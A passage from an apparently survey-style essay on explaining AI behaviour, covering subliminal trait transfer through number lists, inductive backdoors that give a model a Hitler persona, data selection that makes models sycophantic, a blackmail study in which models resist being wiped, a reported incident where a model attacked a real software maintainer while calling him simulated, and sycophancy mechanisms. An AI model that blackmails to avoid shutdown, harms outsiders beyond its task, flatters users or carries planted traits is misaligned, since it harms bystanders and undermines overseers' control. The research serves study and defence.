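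This supports the additive view, because the trait comes from a very large number of small influences, each of which favors the trait on average. It also suggests that we can learn little from a single list. But Chen and colleagues studied only animal preferences, and a student that learns one vector is much simpler than one that changes many weights.

### Tokens on which teachers disagree

The pushes are spread unevenly over the data, which gives defenders of per-example explanation their best reply. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2026) compares teacher models that prefer different animals. Given the same prompt and the same preceding numbers, the teachers usually choose the same next token. When they differ, the researchers call that position a divergence token. For example, the owl teacher might continue with 384 where the cat teacher would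 continue with 391. Roughly 5% to 18% of the tokens were divergence tokens.

Students trained only on the divergence tokens still acquired the trait, while students trained only on the other tokens acquired little or none of it. So a researcher can identify the places in particular lists that caused students to acquire the trait. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) finds a similar concentration by comparing each token's probability under biased and neutral prompts. In an average sequence, five tokens accounted for 67% of the total difference when the bias was a love of owls and 71% when it was malicious answers.

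However, nobody can identify a divergence token from its list alone, because 384 looks like any other number. The owl teacher's own probabilities don't show what a cat teacher would have written. Explaining why the teacher wrote 384 rather than 391 requires a comparison with other teachers, because 391 appears only there. The method would also find few divergence tokens if all the other teachers loved owls, since they would tend to write the same numbers. Rose's researchers would likewise find no difference in smoking if everyone smoked.

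Someone who downloads a dataset of unknown origin has no such teachers, so Weckbecker and colleagues tested whether influence functions could find the responsible tokens without them. For a small Qwen model and a preference for dogs, training on the 10% of tokens with the highest influence had the same effect as training on the whole dataset. Divergence tokens made up 60% of the top 1%, but the top 10% included only a fifth of all divergence tokens. For elephants, the scores separated useful tokens from useless ones much less clearly. When the researchers scored whole lists instead of tokens, the method barely worked on OLMo 3 7B, possibly because averaging over a list hides a few important tokens among many unimportant ones.

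In some cases, training on the tokens with the most negative scores produced the trait about as well as training on those with the most positive scores, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Influence functions also require the investigator to choose a behavior to measure. An investigator who never thinks to ask the model about dogs can't calculate which tokens led it to express a love of dogs.

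A method that receives only one owl list therefore cannot detect the trait. A method can find where the trait comes from if it has suitable teachers to compare, and sometimes if it has the trained model and the right question.

### A correct trace that may not make sense

Hadley and Gultepe point out that even if a trace is correct and 384 did help make the student love owls, we might still not understand how the number is connected to owls. They distinguish between a meaningful link, such as a teacher that loves cats might have if it wrote more nines because people say cats have nine lives, and a link that is an accident of the network's weights.

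To test whether meaningful or accidental links carry the trait, the researchers added random noise to the weights of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and used the same noisy model as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken meaningful links but create more accidental ones. With the noise, the trait passed 1.9 times as strongly in Gemma and 1.3 times as strongly in Llama, averaged over 10 random seeds.

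This shows that accidental links can carry a trait. It is weaker evidence that they do so in an ordinary model, because the noise may have created links that weren't there before. Hadley and Gultepe acknowledge this limitation and tried only one version of the experiment.

They also suggest that similar traits need not produce similar data, so lists from a teacher that loves lions might not resemble lists from one that loves tigers. But Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that similar traits tended to shift the teacher's numbers in similar ways. They trained students on data from teachers with 30 different favorites in each of several categories, and measured how much the probability of every possible answer rose. A teacher that preferred emerald raised the probability of "green" by a larger factor than that of "emerald". In 75% of cases, some other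 answer gained more than the teacher's own favorite, and traits generally passed most strongly within groups such as similar colors. The link between one number and one color may still be an accident, but the pattern across many traits partly follows their meanings.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, suggest how meaningless data can carry a trait. On their account, telling the teacher model to love cats has nearly the same effect as adding one vector to its activations. The vector makes the teacher talk about cats and, as a side effect, changes which numbers it writes. Filtering removes the talk about cats but leaves the numbers. Training the student model to imitate those numbers teaches it the vector, which also makes it love cats.

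In their experiments, undoing the student's change along this vector removed more than half of the acquired trait. As the account predicts, across 16 animals, the preferences that transferred best were generally those whose vector most changed the original model's favorite animal when added directly. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector had no effect, and the preferences didn't transfer. This fits the view that one internal state explains both individual outputs and how often they occur.

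Hadley and Gultepe's results only partly support the single-vector account. When they created the teacher's bias with a vector, the student learned that vector. When they created it with instructions, as Cloud and colleagues usually did, the student's activations only slightly resembled the vector for the animal, and training a vector alone on the data didn't reliably transfer the trait. The two teams used different models and built their vectors differently, so it isn't clear how general the account is. The effect itself may also depend on the training method, since Blank and colleagues got it by training small adapters but not when they updated all the weights of three models.

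### Recovering the trait from whole datasets

A dataset can reveal its trait even when its examples don't. Hu and colleagues show this for teachers that get their trait from a prompt. Let s* be the teacher's prompt and s any other. If the original model receives prompt s, its expected loss on the teacher's data is

loss(s) = constant + KL(outputs under s* ‖ outputs under s)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how different two probability distributions are. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, so no prompt predicts the data better than the one that produced it.

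Finding that prompt means searching a vast number of possible texts. Hu and colleagues first train a "soft prompt", a set of vectors used in place of a written prompt, to predict the data. They then ask the model to repeat its instructions, and they build the reply sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that predict the data best. On number lists from teachers that favored cats, dogs, eagles or owls, 18 of the 20 recovered prompts named the right animal. One began by describing an assistant "with a profound love for cats". The method also worked on lists that had not changed a student's preferences, though it was much less reliable when the teacher's trait came from a vector.

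This explanation is easy to understand and mentions no numbers. It describes how someone produced the dataset, which is arguably what a developer most wants to know, but it doesn't explain why loving cats is associated with one number rather than another.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, look for the trait in the student's weights instead. One teacher writes datasets for several different tasks, and a separate copy of the original model trains on each. The change in weights from each dataset includes a part for the trait and usually a larger part for the skills that the task requires. Averaging the changes isn't enough, because the average still points mostly toward skills. But the trait's part is nearly the same every time, while the skills vary from task to task. So the researchers also divide by the variance across datasets:

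estimated trait direction ∝ S⁻¹ Δ̄

Here Δ̄ is the average change in weights, and S is the table of variances and covariances of the changes.

Suppose three datasets move the weights by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 toward the trait, and by 2, 5 and 8 toward some skill. The average is 1 for the trait and 5 for the skill, so the skill has the larger average. The variances are 0.02 and 6, and dividing each average by its variance gives 50 for the trait and about 0.8 for the skill.

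Egan and colleagues prove that the method finds the trait under three assumptions:

- Every dataset moves the weights toward the trait, and does so more consistently than toward any skill.
- The tasks don't require the trait, so its strength doesn't rise and fall with the use of any skill.
- The datasets are varied enough that the changes specific to one task cancel out in the average.

They tested it with Qwen2.5-7B on 10 tasks, including number lists, code, lists of minerals and summaries of news stories. For each task, they estimated the direction from the other nine and removed it from the student's weights. This eliminated the animal preference with almost no loss of skill. Moving the weights much too far along the same direction made the model mention the animal when answering unrelated questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" A developer could use this method to discover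 an unsuspected trait.

The first assumption was easy to satisfy because the teacher received the same instruction for every task. A trait that appears only under certain conditions might not satisfy it. The method also returns a direction even when there is no trait, so it could pick out a harmless habit that all the datasets share. It begins by averaging, as the additive view recommends, but the step that isolates the trait relies on variance across datasets, so it needs several of them.

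### Harmless examples that combine

The owl lists would mean nothing to a person who read all of them. In other cases, each example is easy to understand, and the trait emerges only from the combination. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model only on distances between an unnamed city and known ones. The model could then identify the city as Paris. One distance places a city somewhere on a circle, and it generally takes three to fix the location.

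In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of inference to give a model a harmful persona. They fine-tuned it on 90 facts about a person, such as a fondness for Wagner's music. Each fact was harmless and could be true of many people, but all 90 matched Adolf Hitler. The model adopted Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned.

To see how this could happen, suppose that a model starts with odds of one in a million that it is supposed to be Hitler, and that each fact multiplies the odds by 1.2. After all 90 facts, the probability is 93%. Removing any one fact would lower it by just over one percentage point, but removing half would lower it to 0.4%. Each fact slightly favors Hitler, unlike the documents with the secret digit. The effects of the facts add up exactly in log odds, but not in probability, which is what matters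 for a rate. A filter that checks each fact separately would probably accept all 90.

Developers can also create a tendency by choosing among existing examples. Hu and colleagues applied a technique called Logit-Linear Selection to a public collection of about 740,000 preference pairs. They told a small model to be extremely sycophantic, measured how much this instruction increased its preference for the chosen answer in each pair, and kept the 25,000 pairs with the largest increases. The researchers who introduced the technique had found that pairs selected this way appear unrelated to the instruction, yet all five models that Hu and colleagues trained on them became more sycophantic than models trained on random pairs. The selection didn't change any of the pairs, just as selecting children who can read for Sober's room didn't teach any of them to read. A developer who checked all 25,000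 pairs would probably find nothing wrong, because the dataset is unusual only in which pairs were selected.

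## Can one sampled answer show what moved the model?

When a model runs without randomness, a tester can find out whether the user's opinion changed an answer by asking the question again without the opinion. Most assistants sample their answers at random, so one rerun shows much less. Suppose that on one question the model is wrong 60% of the time with the opinion and 20% of the time without it. With 100 samples of each, a tester can estimate both probabilities to within about ten points, but can't tell whether a particular wrong answer would have been right if the user had stated no opinion. A rerun without the opinion will be right 80% of the time, but it uses new random draws, which might be what changed the answer.

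### Reusing the random draws

The tester could save the random numbers used to sample the original answer and reuse them on the same prompt with the opinion removed. Any difference between the two answers would then come from removing the opinion, provided the tester also controls the rounding differences that Thinking Machines described.

Suppose the model answers in one word, which is either right or wrong, and the probability of the wrong answer is 0.6 with the opinion and 0.2 without it. The software picks an answer by drawing a number between 0 and 1, where each answer covers a stretch of that range as long as its probability. If the wrong answer always comes first, it covers 0 to 0.6 with the opinion and 0 to 0.2 without it. A draw of 0.5 then gives the wrong answer only with the opinion, while a draw of 0.1 gives it either way. Some programs list the most probable answer first, so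 the wrong answer covers 0 to 0.6 with the opinion but 0.8 to 1 without it. In that case, every draw that gives the wrong answer with the opinion gives the right one without it.

| Random draws in the rerun | Share of wrong answers that become right without the opinion |
|---|---|
| New draws | 80% |
| Same draws, answers in a fixed order | 67% |
| Same draws, most probable answer first | 100% |

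In all three cases, the model is wrong 60% of the time with the opinion and 20% of the time without it. Whether the opinion was responsible for a particular error therefore depends on how a programmer ordered a list, which isn't really a fact about what moved the model. 67% and 100% are also Tian and Pearl's bounds on the probability of causation for this question, so fixing the draws picks a value within the bounds without giving a reason to believe it.

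A more principled version uses the Gumbel-max method, which adds a separate random number to each candidate token's score and picks the highest total. If the tester reuses those numbers with a new prompt, another token can replace the original one only if its probability has grown by a larger factor than the original's. In the example, this seemingly reasonable restriction amounts to assuming "no prevention", so the method gives 67%. With longer answers, once the two runs differ by a single token, they continue from different texts, and the saved numbers no longer apply to corresponding choices.

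Fixed draws are more useful for measuring rates. If the chance of an error on every question is 12% with the opinion and 4% without it, reusing the draws in a fixed order roughly halves the number of runs needed to measure the gap. For a single answer, the better-defined question is how much something changed its probability, which a tester can measure by sampling repeatedly.

### Resampling a reasoning trace

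Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, apply this idea to reasoning traces. They argue that researchers can't learn what drives a reasoning model from one trace, because the model could have written many others for the same prompt. Their method cuts a trace just before a chosen sentence and lets the model continue from there 100 times. Some continuations begin with a sentence that means roughly the same as the original, and others begin with something different. The importance of sentence Sᵢ is

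importance(Sᵢ) = KL(outcomes when the new sentence differs in meaning ‖ outcomes with Sᵢ in place)

If the model blackmails someone 60% of the time when the sentence is present and 50% of the time when it is absent, the sentence's importance is about 0.02.

This measure can understate the importance of an idea that the model returns to. If researchers remove the sentence "I could threaten him", the model may write something similar three sentences later and reach the same decision. The sentence looks unimportant for the same reason that one of two duplicate training examples does. Macar and colleagues therefore remove the idea each time it reappears, and call the number of removals needed its resilience. They then recalculate importance using only continuations in which the idea never returns.

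The second measure handles repetition better, but it selects continuations by what happened after the cut. Short continuations have fewer chances to repeat an idea, so they will be overrepresented, and they may lead to different decisions for other reasons. Both measures also ignore direction. A sentence that makes blackmail more likely can have the same importance as one that makes it less likely, so averaging these scores, like averaging absolute SHAP values, doesn't show direction.

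### Stated self-preservation in the blackmail study

Macar and colleagues tested four open-weight reasoning models in a scenario where a company's AI assistant learns from its email that an executive is having an affair and plans to wipe the assistant that afternoon. They collected 20 traces ending in blackmail from each model and resampled every sentence 100 times. A judge model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

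Some traces contained sentences that read like the model's motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These sentences had the lowest resilience of any category, disappearing for good after about one to four removals. Their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a shift of two to four percentage points if blackmail and no blackmail were the only outcomes and about equally likely. Sentences that formed a plan mattered more, but only the second measure showed this difference. The first gave all categories roughly similar scores.

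The finding about plans shows where the model committed to blackmail but not why, because a sentence proposing to threaten the executive is nearly the decision itself.

The finding about self-preservation is more surprising, and it is good evidence that the stated motive had little effect in these traces. It doesn't show that the threat of being wiped had little effect, because that threat is in the prompt and so is present for every continuation, and a model could respond to it without writing about survival. Rose's smokers present the same difficulty, and the remedy is the same, which is to compare prompts with and without the planned wipe. Macar and colleagues don't consider their result definitive, because they studied only the text and the model's internal state might differ from it.

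They also tested whether adding sentences could prevent blackmail, inserting expressions of doubt, ethical concern or similar thoughts at the five most important positions in each trace. Handwritten sentences and sentences borrowed from other traces had effects near zero. Sentences the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail entirely. Models often ignored or quickly reversed an insertion that didn't fit, so a researcher who tried only handwritten edits might wrongly conclude that the reasoning had no effect on the decision.

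### A hint with no decisive sentence

Sometimes a trace doesn't mention the cause. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with or without a remark suggesting a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". For each question, they sampled 100 answers with the remark and 100 without it. They kept 40 questions on which the remark raised the probability of the hinted answer by more than ten percentage points. For each of these, they chose one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor.

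They then gave the model the question without the hint, followed by the first sentence of this trace, and sampled 100 endings. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The share of endings with the hinted answer usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. The hint had apparently influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall, and the resulting text made the hinted answer more likely even without the hint.

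Part of the climb would happen even without a hint, because any trace that ends in answer B must make B more probable somewhere along the way. The gradual shape is therefore more informative than the climb itself, and a good comparison would use traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. The word "Wait", which often signals that a model is reconsidering, also appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint. That result avoids the problem because it covers all the traces.

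These were also questions on which the hint changed the model's answer. Macar and colleagues note that such hints fail to change the answer more than 80% of the time, and take this as a sign that the reasoning is genuine but biased, rather than a justification for an answer the model has already chosen.

### Why a trace's sentences can't explain its prompt's rate

Resampling gives each sentence a credit, the change in the probability of an outcome when the model writes it. Let p₀ be the probability before the reasoning starts, and pᵢ the probability after sentence i. The credits in a trace with N sentences add up exactly:

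(p₁ − p₀) + (p₂ − p₁) + … + (p_N − p_(N−1)) = p_N − p₀

By the end of the trace the answer is settled, so p_N is 1 or 0. This seems to support the additive view, since the credits fully account for how the model got from its starting probability to its answer.

But suppose p₀ is 60% and the tester examines 100 typical traces for the same prompt. In each of the 60 traces that end in a wrong answer, the credits add up to +0.4, for a total of 24. In each of the 40 that end in a right answer, they add up to −0.6, for a total of −24. The overall total is zero, as it would be for any value of p₀. The credits explain why some traces went wrong and others didn't, but they can't explain why this prompt produces errors 60% of the time rather than 20%. Someone who scored only the wrong answers would get a positive total and might mistake it for an explanation of the error rate.

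Moving a trace to another prompt avoids this, because it compares what the model wrote with the hint to what it would have written without it. If a tester did this for a representative sample of hinted traces, the credits would on average equal the gap between the two rates, as long as the hint affected the answer only through the text. Explaining a rate through reasoning traces therefore takes many traces from each of two conditions. Researchers have collected such traces for hiring bias.

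### Names on resumes

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models to screen job applicants whose resumes differed only in signs of race and gender, such as names. In simple tests, instructions to avoid bias worked well. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points. The differences consistently favored Black candidates over White ones and women over men, in models from several developers.

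The reasoning traces contained neutral justifications for the decisions, so a reader who checked them one at a time would have found ordinary reasons for accepting or rejecting people. Yet race and gender did affect the decisions. When Karvonen and Marks moved the models' activations to a neutral midpoint along directions for race and gender, the differences fell below 2.5 points in every case.

Macar and colleagues investigated how a name could change the decision without appearing among the reasons. They used Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and eight prompts for an information technology job on which its decisions varied. The model recommended an interview 46% of the time on average. For each resume, they tried four names, suggesting a Black or White man or woman, and collected 500 traces per name, or 16,000 in all. They grouped the sentences for each resume by meaning, after replacing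 names and pronouns with neutral words, and calculated

effect of a kind of sentence = average of (interview probability just after it − interview probability just before it)

The model was run only once from each point in each trace, so each difference was −1, 0 or 1. A single difference provides almost no evidence about a sentence, but the average over 1,000 appearances of similar sentences would have a standard error of about two percentage points.

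Sentences that described the candidate as too senior for the job had some of the strongest negative effects. Sentences about irrelevant strengths, such as being bilingual, often hurt too. The researchers then compared traces for Black women with traces for White men, the pair with the largest difference in interview rates. Sentences that helped a candidate tended to appear more often for Black women, and those that hurt, more often for White men. The correlation was weak (0.25) but statistically significant.

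### From frequencies of reasons to a gap

A mediation analysis estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through some intermediate step, here the kinds of sentence in the trace. In its simplest form, it divides the gap as follows:

gap = Σₖ aₖbₖ + remainder

Here aₖ is the difference between the two groups in how often sentences of kind k appear, and bₖ is how much the interview rate differs between traces with and without such a sentence, other things equal. Suppose that the gap is 12 points and only two kinds of sentence matter:

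| Kind of sentence | In Black women's traces | In White men's traces | Difference in interview rate | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate is overqualified | 30% | 50% | −30 points | 6.0 points |
| Experience fits the job | 55% | 40% | +22 points | 3.3 points |

The two kinds of sentence account for 9.3 of the 12 points, or 77.5%. The numbers in the table are invented, but 77.5% is the average Macar and colleagues found across their eight resumes.

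The example shows why individual traces looked fair. A model that rejects a White man as overqualified might reject a Black woman for the same reason, and the reason might count equally against both. The bias is in aₖ, how often the model uses that reason, which no single trace can show. A perfect account of which sentences led to each rejection would supply every bₖ but miss the influence of the candidate's name. The frequencies alone wouldn't show which differences mattered, so the explanation of the gap uses both. This fits the view that single answers and rates are separate questions whose answers can inform each other.

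But the 77.5% is a rough estimate and may well be too high. Macar and colleagues calculated it by regression on the original traces, without resampling, and a regression can't distinguish a sentence that changes the decision from one that announces it. They note that "Therefore, the answer is no" goes with a rejection 99% of the time but has a tiny causal effect, because the earlier reasoning has already determined the answer. If one kind of sentence in the regression consists of such announcements, it could statistically account for nearly the entire gap without explaining any of it. Combining the differences in frequency with the effects measured by resampling would largely solve this problem.

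The percentage is also unstable when the gap is small, since it divides by the gap, and the mediation was statistically significant for only five of the eight resumes. *Thought Branches* describes 32 groups of sentences per resume but uses 16 in the mediation model, and coarser groups could hide differences in wording that affect the decision. The remaining 22.5% may therefore include effects that pass through the text. The study tested one small model, on eight prompts chosen because the model's decisions on them varied. A name that shifts a candidate's chances from 99% to 97% might influence the decision differently.

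Even a precise estimate would not explain why the model associates certain reasons with certain names. It would show only that the name changes the reasons and the reasons change the decision. The model presumably learned the association in training, and the experiment with activations locates part of it inside the network.

### Replaying an incident

Researchers can also use resampling to investigate a model's past actions. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested models on a cybersecurity challenge with internet access, and some of them acted against real people outside the test. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, counts 10 such runs out of 122. Claude Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, it tried to attack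 a software maintainer who had nothing to do with the test, while describing the maintainer as part of the simulation. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Nine out of 43 is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. Reading the trace of a single serious attack, however closely, can't show whether the attack was a fluke or what would have prevented it. The model said it believed the maintainer was simulated, so an obvious explanation is that it misunderstood the situation and would have stopped if it had known the maintainer was real.

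Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its working history with a summary. The researchers took a summary from just before a key step in the attack, removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated, and added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was real and unconnected with the test. They let the model continue from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, while another program generated the results of its actions so that nothing reached the internet. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels of clarification. Separately, they asked the model directly about the maintainer.

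After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that continuing the attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. But with all 16 clarifications in the summary, it still continued the attack in 25 out of 25 runs. When the investigators also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three out of 25.

These replays show that the attack was not a fluke, at least from that point in the run, because a result of 25 out of 25 is consistent with a true rate of stopping of at most about 11%. They also show that a lack of information was not the main problem, because information that changed the model's answers to questions didn't change its actions. The explicit prohibition had a large effect, which suggests that the model could use the information in the summary but didn't treat harm to an outsider as a sufficient reason to stop.

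They don't show what role the model's statements about simulation played during the attack. Mythos 5 made such statements more often as its attacks continued, although a judge model found that the new evidence pointed against simulation in 18 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues interpret this as "motivated reasoning", in which the model favors conclusions that let it finish the task. If so, the statements may have affected the outcome as little as the sentences about survival did in the blackmail study, or they may have been necessary for the attack to continue. Resampling the statements could help distinguish these possibilities, but the investigators changed the summary instead.

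Replays from one moment also give a rate only for that moment. To see how common the behavior was in general, the investigators built 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind and ran eight models on them:

| Model | Runs | Runs with an attempted attack on an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
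| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Mythos 5's rates of 21%, 100% and 60% in the three sets of runs don't conflict. They cover different situations, and the 21% also includes less serious actions.

The differences between models are too large to be due to chance, but their meaning is less clear. Newer Claude models attacked much less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that their alignment was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% may not indicate how it would behave on the real internet.

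Here, individual traces show a difference that the rates don't. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never attacked, but Opus 5.5's reasoning for not attacking mostly cited harm or the limits of the task, while GPT-5.5's mostly cited practical obstacles. If those are the real reasons, GPT-5.5 would attack more often where attacking was easier, and Opus 5.5 might not. The blackmail study gives grounds for doubting a model's stated reasons, but a tester could check these by removing the obstacles and measuring the rates again.

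Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 for completing tasks even when its reasoning was invalid. Replays of the finished model can't test this because they all share the same training. The investigators also didn't have details of that training.

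## Is a named tendency one mechanism or several?

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both had an attack rate of zero in the simulated cybersecurity scenarios, but their reasoning suggested different causes. Two sycophantic answers from the same model can also have different causes. Carefully explaining a few answers may be enough to explain the tendency if one mechanism produces everything that testers call sycophancy, but if several do, testers have to sort the answers by cause first.

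### An average that describes no answer

Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers to users who state a wrong opinion and also claim to be experts. It would have made none of these errors if the prompts had contained neither the opinion nor the claim. Fifty of the errors depend wholly on the opinion. The other 50 depend wholly on the claimed expertise, perhaps because the model skips basic checks when it answers experts. Averaged over all 100 errors, the opinion and the claimed expertise each get 50% of the credit, even though each individual error is due entirely to one or the other.

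Two very different models would get the same averages from Shapley values:

| What the 100 errors depend on | Average credit for the opinion | Errors left after removing only the opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Half on the opinion, half on the expertise | 50% | 50 |
| All need both | 50% | 0 |
| Either one is enough for all | 50% | 100 |

The separate credits distinguish the first model from the other two, but not the second from the third, because those two both split the credit 50–50 on every answer. To tell those two apart, a tester has to remove the opinion and the claim separately and together.

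For the first model, the average correctly predicts that removing the opinion will halve the errors, but only on the same mix of prompts.

### Agreement and praise

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct case for several mechanisms. It compares three behaviors. Sycophantic agreement means repeating a user's false claim, such as 18 − 12 = 5, even though the model answers correctly when asked neutrally. Genuine agreement means repeating a true claim. Sycophantic praise means flattering the user ("You are brilliant"), whether or not the claim is true.

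They used arithmetic problems and eight sets of simple facts. For each behavior, they found a direction in much the same way as researchers build a persona vector. They then compared the directions at each layer of Qwen3-30B using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In layers 2 to 10, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07, though it rose somewhat after layer 30. The similarity between the praise direction and each agreement direction stayed below 0.2 at every layer. The pattern was similar in four other models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

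The team then steered three models along each direction. The table gives the average change in the target behavior across layers, in percentage points, with the largest change in either of the other two behaviors in parentheses:

| Direction | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 (1.0) | 10.4 (1.5) | 7.1 (0.6) |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 (0.4) | 4.1 (0.2) | 7.6 (2.2) |
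| Praise | 9.3 (0.4) | 3.9 (0.0) | 38.8 (7.9) |

Steering still worked after the team removed the other two behaviors' directions from the activations. The results were less clear on a benchmark of longer conversations in which users build on false assumptions. Steering toward sycophantic agreement made Qwen3-30B give in about a quarter of a turn earlier, while steering along the genuine-agreement direction had almost no effect on when it gave in. But the two directions had similar effects on how often the model changed its position.

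These results show that a model can flatter without agreeing, or agree without flattering. They are weaker evidence about why models do either in ordinary use. The researchers created the examples of praise by adding compliments to answers, regardless of whether the answers agreed with the user. If one internal state normally made a model both agree and flatter, the connection would not show up in this dataset.

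A simpler explanation also fits the split between the two kinds of agreement. The two kinds differ in whether the user's claim is true, so a model with one mechanism for agreeing and a separate representation of truth would show the same geometry.

### Steering against all agreement

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* seems to conflict with these results because its steering direction reduced both sycophantic and factual agreement. The study tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on both sides of 25 topics, such as "Cats are better than dogs" and "Dogs are better than cats". On seven topics, the model usually agreed with whichever side the user took. Its average agreement on these was 93%, close to its 96% agreement with well-established facts. Steering reduced agreement by 89% on the seven topics and by 14% on the facts.

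The conflict is probably smaller than it looks. The dual-stance direction came from contrasting all agreement with all disagreement, so its construction did not separate deference from honest agreement. The study also steered at layer 8 of 32, and Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the two kinds of agreement share a direction in early layers.

The much larger effect on sycophantic topics could still mean that a different mechanism supports factual agreement. The activations for the two kinds of agreement overlapped less than those for random halves of the same data (0.15 against 0.32 on a scale where 1 is complete overlap). However, five of the seven sycophantic topics were matters of taste, such as tea and coffee, so the activations may differ because the model was discussing preferences in one case and facts in the other.

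The sycophancy also depended on the prompt, which asked the model to respond as a friend in a casual conversation. With a neutral prompt, agreement on the seven topics fell from 93% to 5% without any steering. Explaining these answers only by an internal direction would leave out the prompt's large effect.

### Stated opinions and "Are you sure?"

Some of the best evidence for a shared mechanism comes from Chen and colleagues, who used the helium and hydrogen example to study attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They inserted each head's output from a run without the user's opinion into the run with the opinion, then measured how far the model moved back toward the correct answer.

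In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the opinion began to affect the last token of the prompt around layer 12, but the model did not begin retrieving an answer until layer 17. A few early attention heads caused most of this effect. Replacing the outputs of the top four heads cut the rate of sycophantic answers from 100% (by construction) to 13.5%.

The researchers then changed how the user stated the opinion. They used questions without multiple-choice options, had the user object after a first answer, and had the user describe the wrong answer without naming it (hydrogen became "the lightest and most abundant element"). In each case, eight of the ten most important early heads were the same as before. For this kind of sycophancy, explaining a few answers might be enough to explain the tendency, at least within one model.

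But when the user said only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", just four of the ten heads were the same. Several of the others represented the model's original correct answer and seemed to suppress it. This makes sense because the user had offered no alternative for the model to copy. On questions it could answer unaided, Llama gave in to at least one wrong opinion 32.8% of the time and to expressed doubt alone 38.6% of the time. A benchmark that combined the two cases would report one rate for what appear to be two partly different mechanisms.

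Most of the early heads already had an effect before instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Seven of the top ten heads were the same in both models, but the strongest heads had more than twice the effect in the assistant. So later training can make a behavior more frequent by strengthening an existing mechanism.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, also argues for a shared mechanism, but one with the opposite effect on sycophancy. In each of twelve open-weight models, a small set of heads signals that a statement is wrong, both when the model judges the statement alone and when a user presses it to agree. Disabling these heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% and barely changed factual accuracy, whereas disabling the heads that Chen and colleagues found reduces sycophancy.

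These findings are compatible if one set of heads brings in the user's opinion and another helps the model resist it. Chen and colleagues suggest that Pandey's heads reflect truthfulness rather than opinion. A sycophantic answer might then require both a strong opinion signal and a weak error signal. Whether that counts as one mechanism or two is partly a matter of definition, but a developer would need to know about both parts, since changing either could change how often the model is sycophantic.

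### Claims and credentials

*Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing the hypothetical split between opinion and expertise. Each prompt contains an expert's credentials, a statement that the expert endorses a wrong answer, and a multiple-choice question. The researchers gave 855 such prompts, in six arrangements, to each of five models with about eight billion parameters.

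They used Integrated Gradients to credit each answer to the words in the prompt, and then calculated

authority share = positive credit for the expert's text / positive credit for the expert's text and the question

This share was higher on average for sycophantic answers than for correct ones in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and arrangement, and the difference was statistically significant in 24. In four of the five models, the expert's claim also received a larger part of the authority credit in sycophantic answers than in correct ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed no such difference.

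These are averages, so they can't show whether a minority of answers depended mainly on the credentials. They also don't show that credentials are unimportant, because every prompt described a similarly qualified expert. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) did vary the source of a false claim, and found that models followed apparently credible sources far more often than they followed the user.

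Nguyen and colleagues also built a steering vector from the most influential words. It reduced sycophancy in all 30 combinations, in the best case from 96% to 25%. However, a model that picked among the four options at random would match the expert's wrong answer 25% of the time, and the best results for four of the five models were between 24% and 26%. The steering may therefore have disrupted the models' ability to answer, which weakens the evidence for a shared mechanism. The share of correct answers would be a better measure of success.

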